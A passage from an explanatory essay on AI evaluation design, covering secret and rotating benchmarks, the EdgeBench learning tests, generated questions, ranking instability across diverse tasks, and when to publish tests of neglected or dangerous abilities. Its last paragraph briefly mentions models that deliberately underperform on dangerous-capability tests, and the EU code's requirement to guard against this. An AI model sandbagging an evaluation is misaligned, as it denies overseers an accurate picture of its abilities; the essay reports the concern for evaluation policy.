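Developers can practise the same kind of task even when a test is secret, since everyone knows the format. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the problems and the hidden tests. Replacing a test every year breaks the record of progress unless someone runs the same models on both versions. Secret and rotating tests are therefore best for checking whether progress on a popular public test is real, and less useful for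 tracking one ability over many years.

### Testing whether models can learn

Tests of learning have the greatest potential benefit, because if a model could learn any job from a few days of practice, evaluators could test that one ability and worry much less about the others. EBR-bench tests learning with a board game. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, uses 134 tasks in science, software, office work and other fields. A model works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own checks or submit its work to a hidden judge, then use the feedback to improve.

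Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta}$$

where $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the score the model would eventually reach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. If $S_{\max}$ is 60, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model scores 30 after two hours and 45 after six.

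The almost perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a best score so far cannot fall and averaging many such curves smooths out their jumps and plateaus. Models also did better with continuous experience than with independent restarts, which is better evidence of learning. ByteDance also reports that learning speed has roughly doubled every three months.

*EdgeBench* is expensive to run. Five models made three 12-hour attempts at each task, or about 24,000 hours in all, and longer runs brought the total to roughly 38,000. Its tasks also give much better feedback than most jobs do. Someone who uses a model to write to relatives in a little-tested dialect has no hidden judge to score each draft, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still not learn the dialect from its users.

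### Generating cheap questions

A program can write test questions at almost no cost, as Epoch AI's chess puzzles show. The evaluator can produce as many as needed, at the difficulty needed, and new questions can't have leaked.

Generated tests work best for mathematics, logic and games, where a program can also grade the answers, but these subjects already have plenty of tests. Developers can also generate similar questions for training, and the resulting skill may be narrow. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, practice on knights and knaves problems did little to improve performance on other puzzles. Generated tests are most useful for studying one narrow skill carefully, and a good score supports few conclusions about other skills.

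Epoch AI has gone further by using unsolved mathematics problems. A program can check a proposed solution, but no one has solved the problems yet, so there is no answer to leak. The method works only for problems whose solutions people can recognise but cannot yet produce.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

The priority rule favours tests that disagree with existing ones, and such tests make an overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark with an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. They give an example with nine tasks and three models, called A, B and C here. Adding a fourth model, D, doesn't change the order of the first three on any task:

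| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat other models. In one paper's example, models A and B have ten wins each before model D is added. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16, although neither A nor B has changed. (The paper gives A 17 wins, apparently by mistake.)

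Averaging the scores avoids this problem but gives less weight to tests on which the models' scores are closer together. If an evaluator replaced half of one test's answer key with random answers, the models would on average keep their order on that test, but the gaps between their scores would shrink. The test would then count for less in the average, and the overall ranking might change.

Zhang and Hardt measured both properties in 18 benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after irrelevant changes like these. No benchmark did better than a straight line between one test repeated many times, which is perfectly stable, and a set of random rankings, which is as diverse as possible.

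In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that the problem isn't inevitable. Zhang and Hardt draw on Arrow's theorem from voting theory, which allows every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. Suppose all the models can be placed on a line from small and fast to large and accurate, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from a particular point on that line. A majority vote between each pair of models then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the others.

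They checked this on a version of MMLU that records accuracy, speed and other measures for 57 subjects. The condition held for all the subjects in 1,426 (41 per cent) of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Yet in 51 of the subjects they found three models where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

The reply weakens the claim that stable rankings are impossible, but it doesn't help much with neglected abilities. Gordienko and colleagues combine different measures of the same subject, while Zhang and Hardt combine different tasks. The condition is also most likely to hold when models differ mainly along one dimension, which is when a new test adds the least information. The simplest solution is to publish a separate score for each ability. Readers who want an overall ranking can then choose their own weights, and a test of an unusual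 ability doesn't have to rank models the same way as the other tests.

### Publishing a test of a neglected ability

A published test can get developers to work on a neglected capability, but it can also become a narrow target. Suppose publishing a dialect test leads developers to train for it, scores rise by 30 points, and a third of the improvement carries over to ordinary conversation. Users get a 10-point improvement they wouldn't otherwise have had, but the rise in scores is three times as large. Users are still better off unless developers took the effort away from something users needed more.

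An evaluator that also wants an accurate measure could publish one test and keep another, in a different format, private. Chicago's state exam unintentionally served as a second test when its results did not confirm the gains on the Iowa test. *EdgeBench* partly follows this approach, since ByteDance has released 51 of its 134 tasks, but the published and unpublished tasks share a format. A second test adds to the cost, so it makes most sense for abilities important enough to justify the expense. For other abilities, publishing the only test is usually better than keeping it secret, because a narrow target is better than none when nobody is training for the ability.

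### Publishing a test of a dangerous one

That reasoning fails for dangerous abilities, because a higher score may be harmful. Governments and companies could use a public test of hacking skill to see when they need stronger defences. But the test would also give developers a score to raise, and some have a reason to raise it, because defenders need the same skills as attackers to find security flaws. Developers have less to gain commercially from a high score in self-replication. Anyone with an open model could also use a published test with an automatic grader as a nearly ready-made training environment.

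The case for full publication is that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims only if they can see and rerun the tests. Reporting only to the developer and the government keeps dangerous material private, but the public then has to trust them both. As a compromise, an evaluator could keep the tasks secret and publish the scores, or publish only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A yes-or-no result gives developers less to advertise but hides how close a model is to the threshold.

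The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines several of these positions. Developers must report the relevant results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They also promise not to train on material from outside evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings. Developers can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

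These rules would let a serious finding reach the public fairly quickly while leaving time to fix the problem. The exception is necessary but hard to police, because the developer benefits from delay and knows most about the risk. ARC Prize can be stricter because its puzzles aren't dangerous. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's public release and doesn't let sponsors postpone them.

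Under regulation, a developer may also prefer a low score on a dangerous ability if a high one brings extra obligations or stops a release. It could get a low score simply by testing the model carelessly. The code therefore requires developers to use methods that bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. An outside evaluator has less reason to want a low score, but it can meet this standard only if the developer gives it enough time and access, including to a version of the model with few safeguards.
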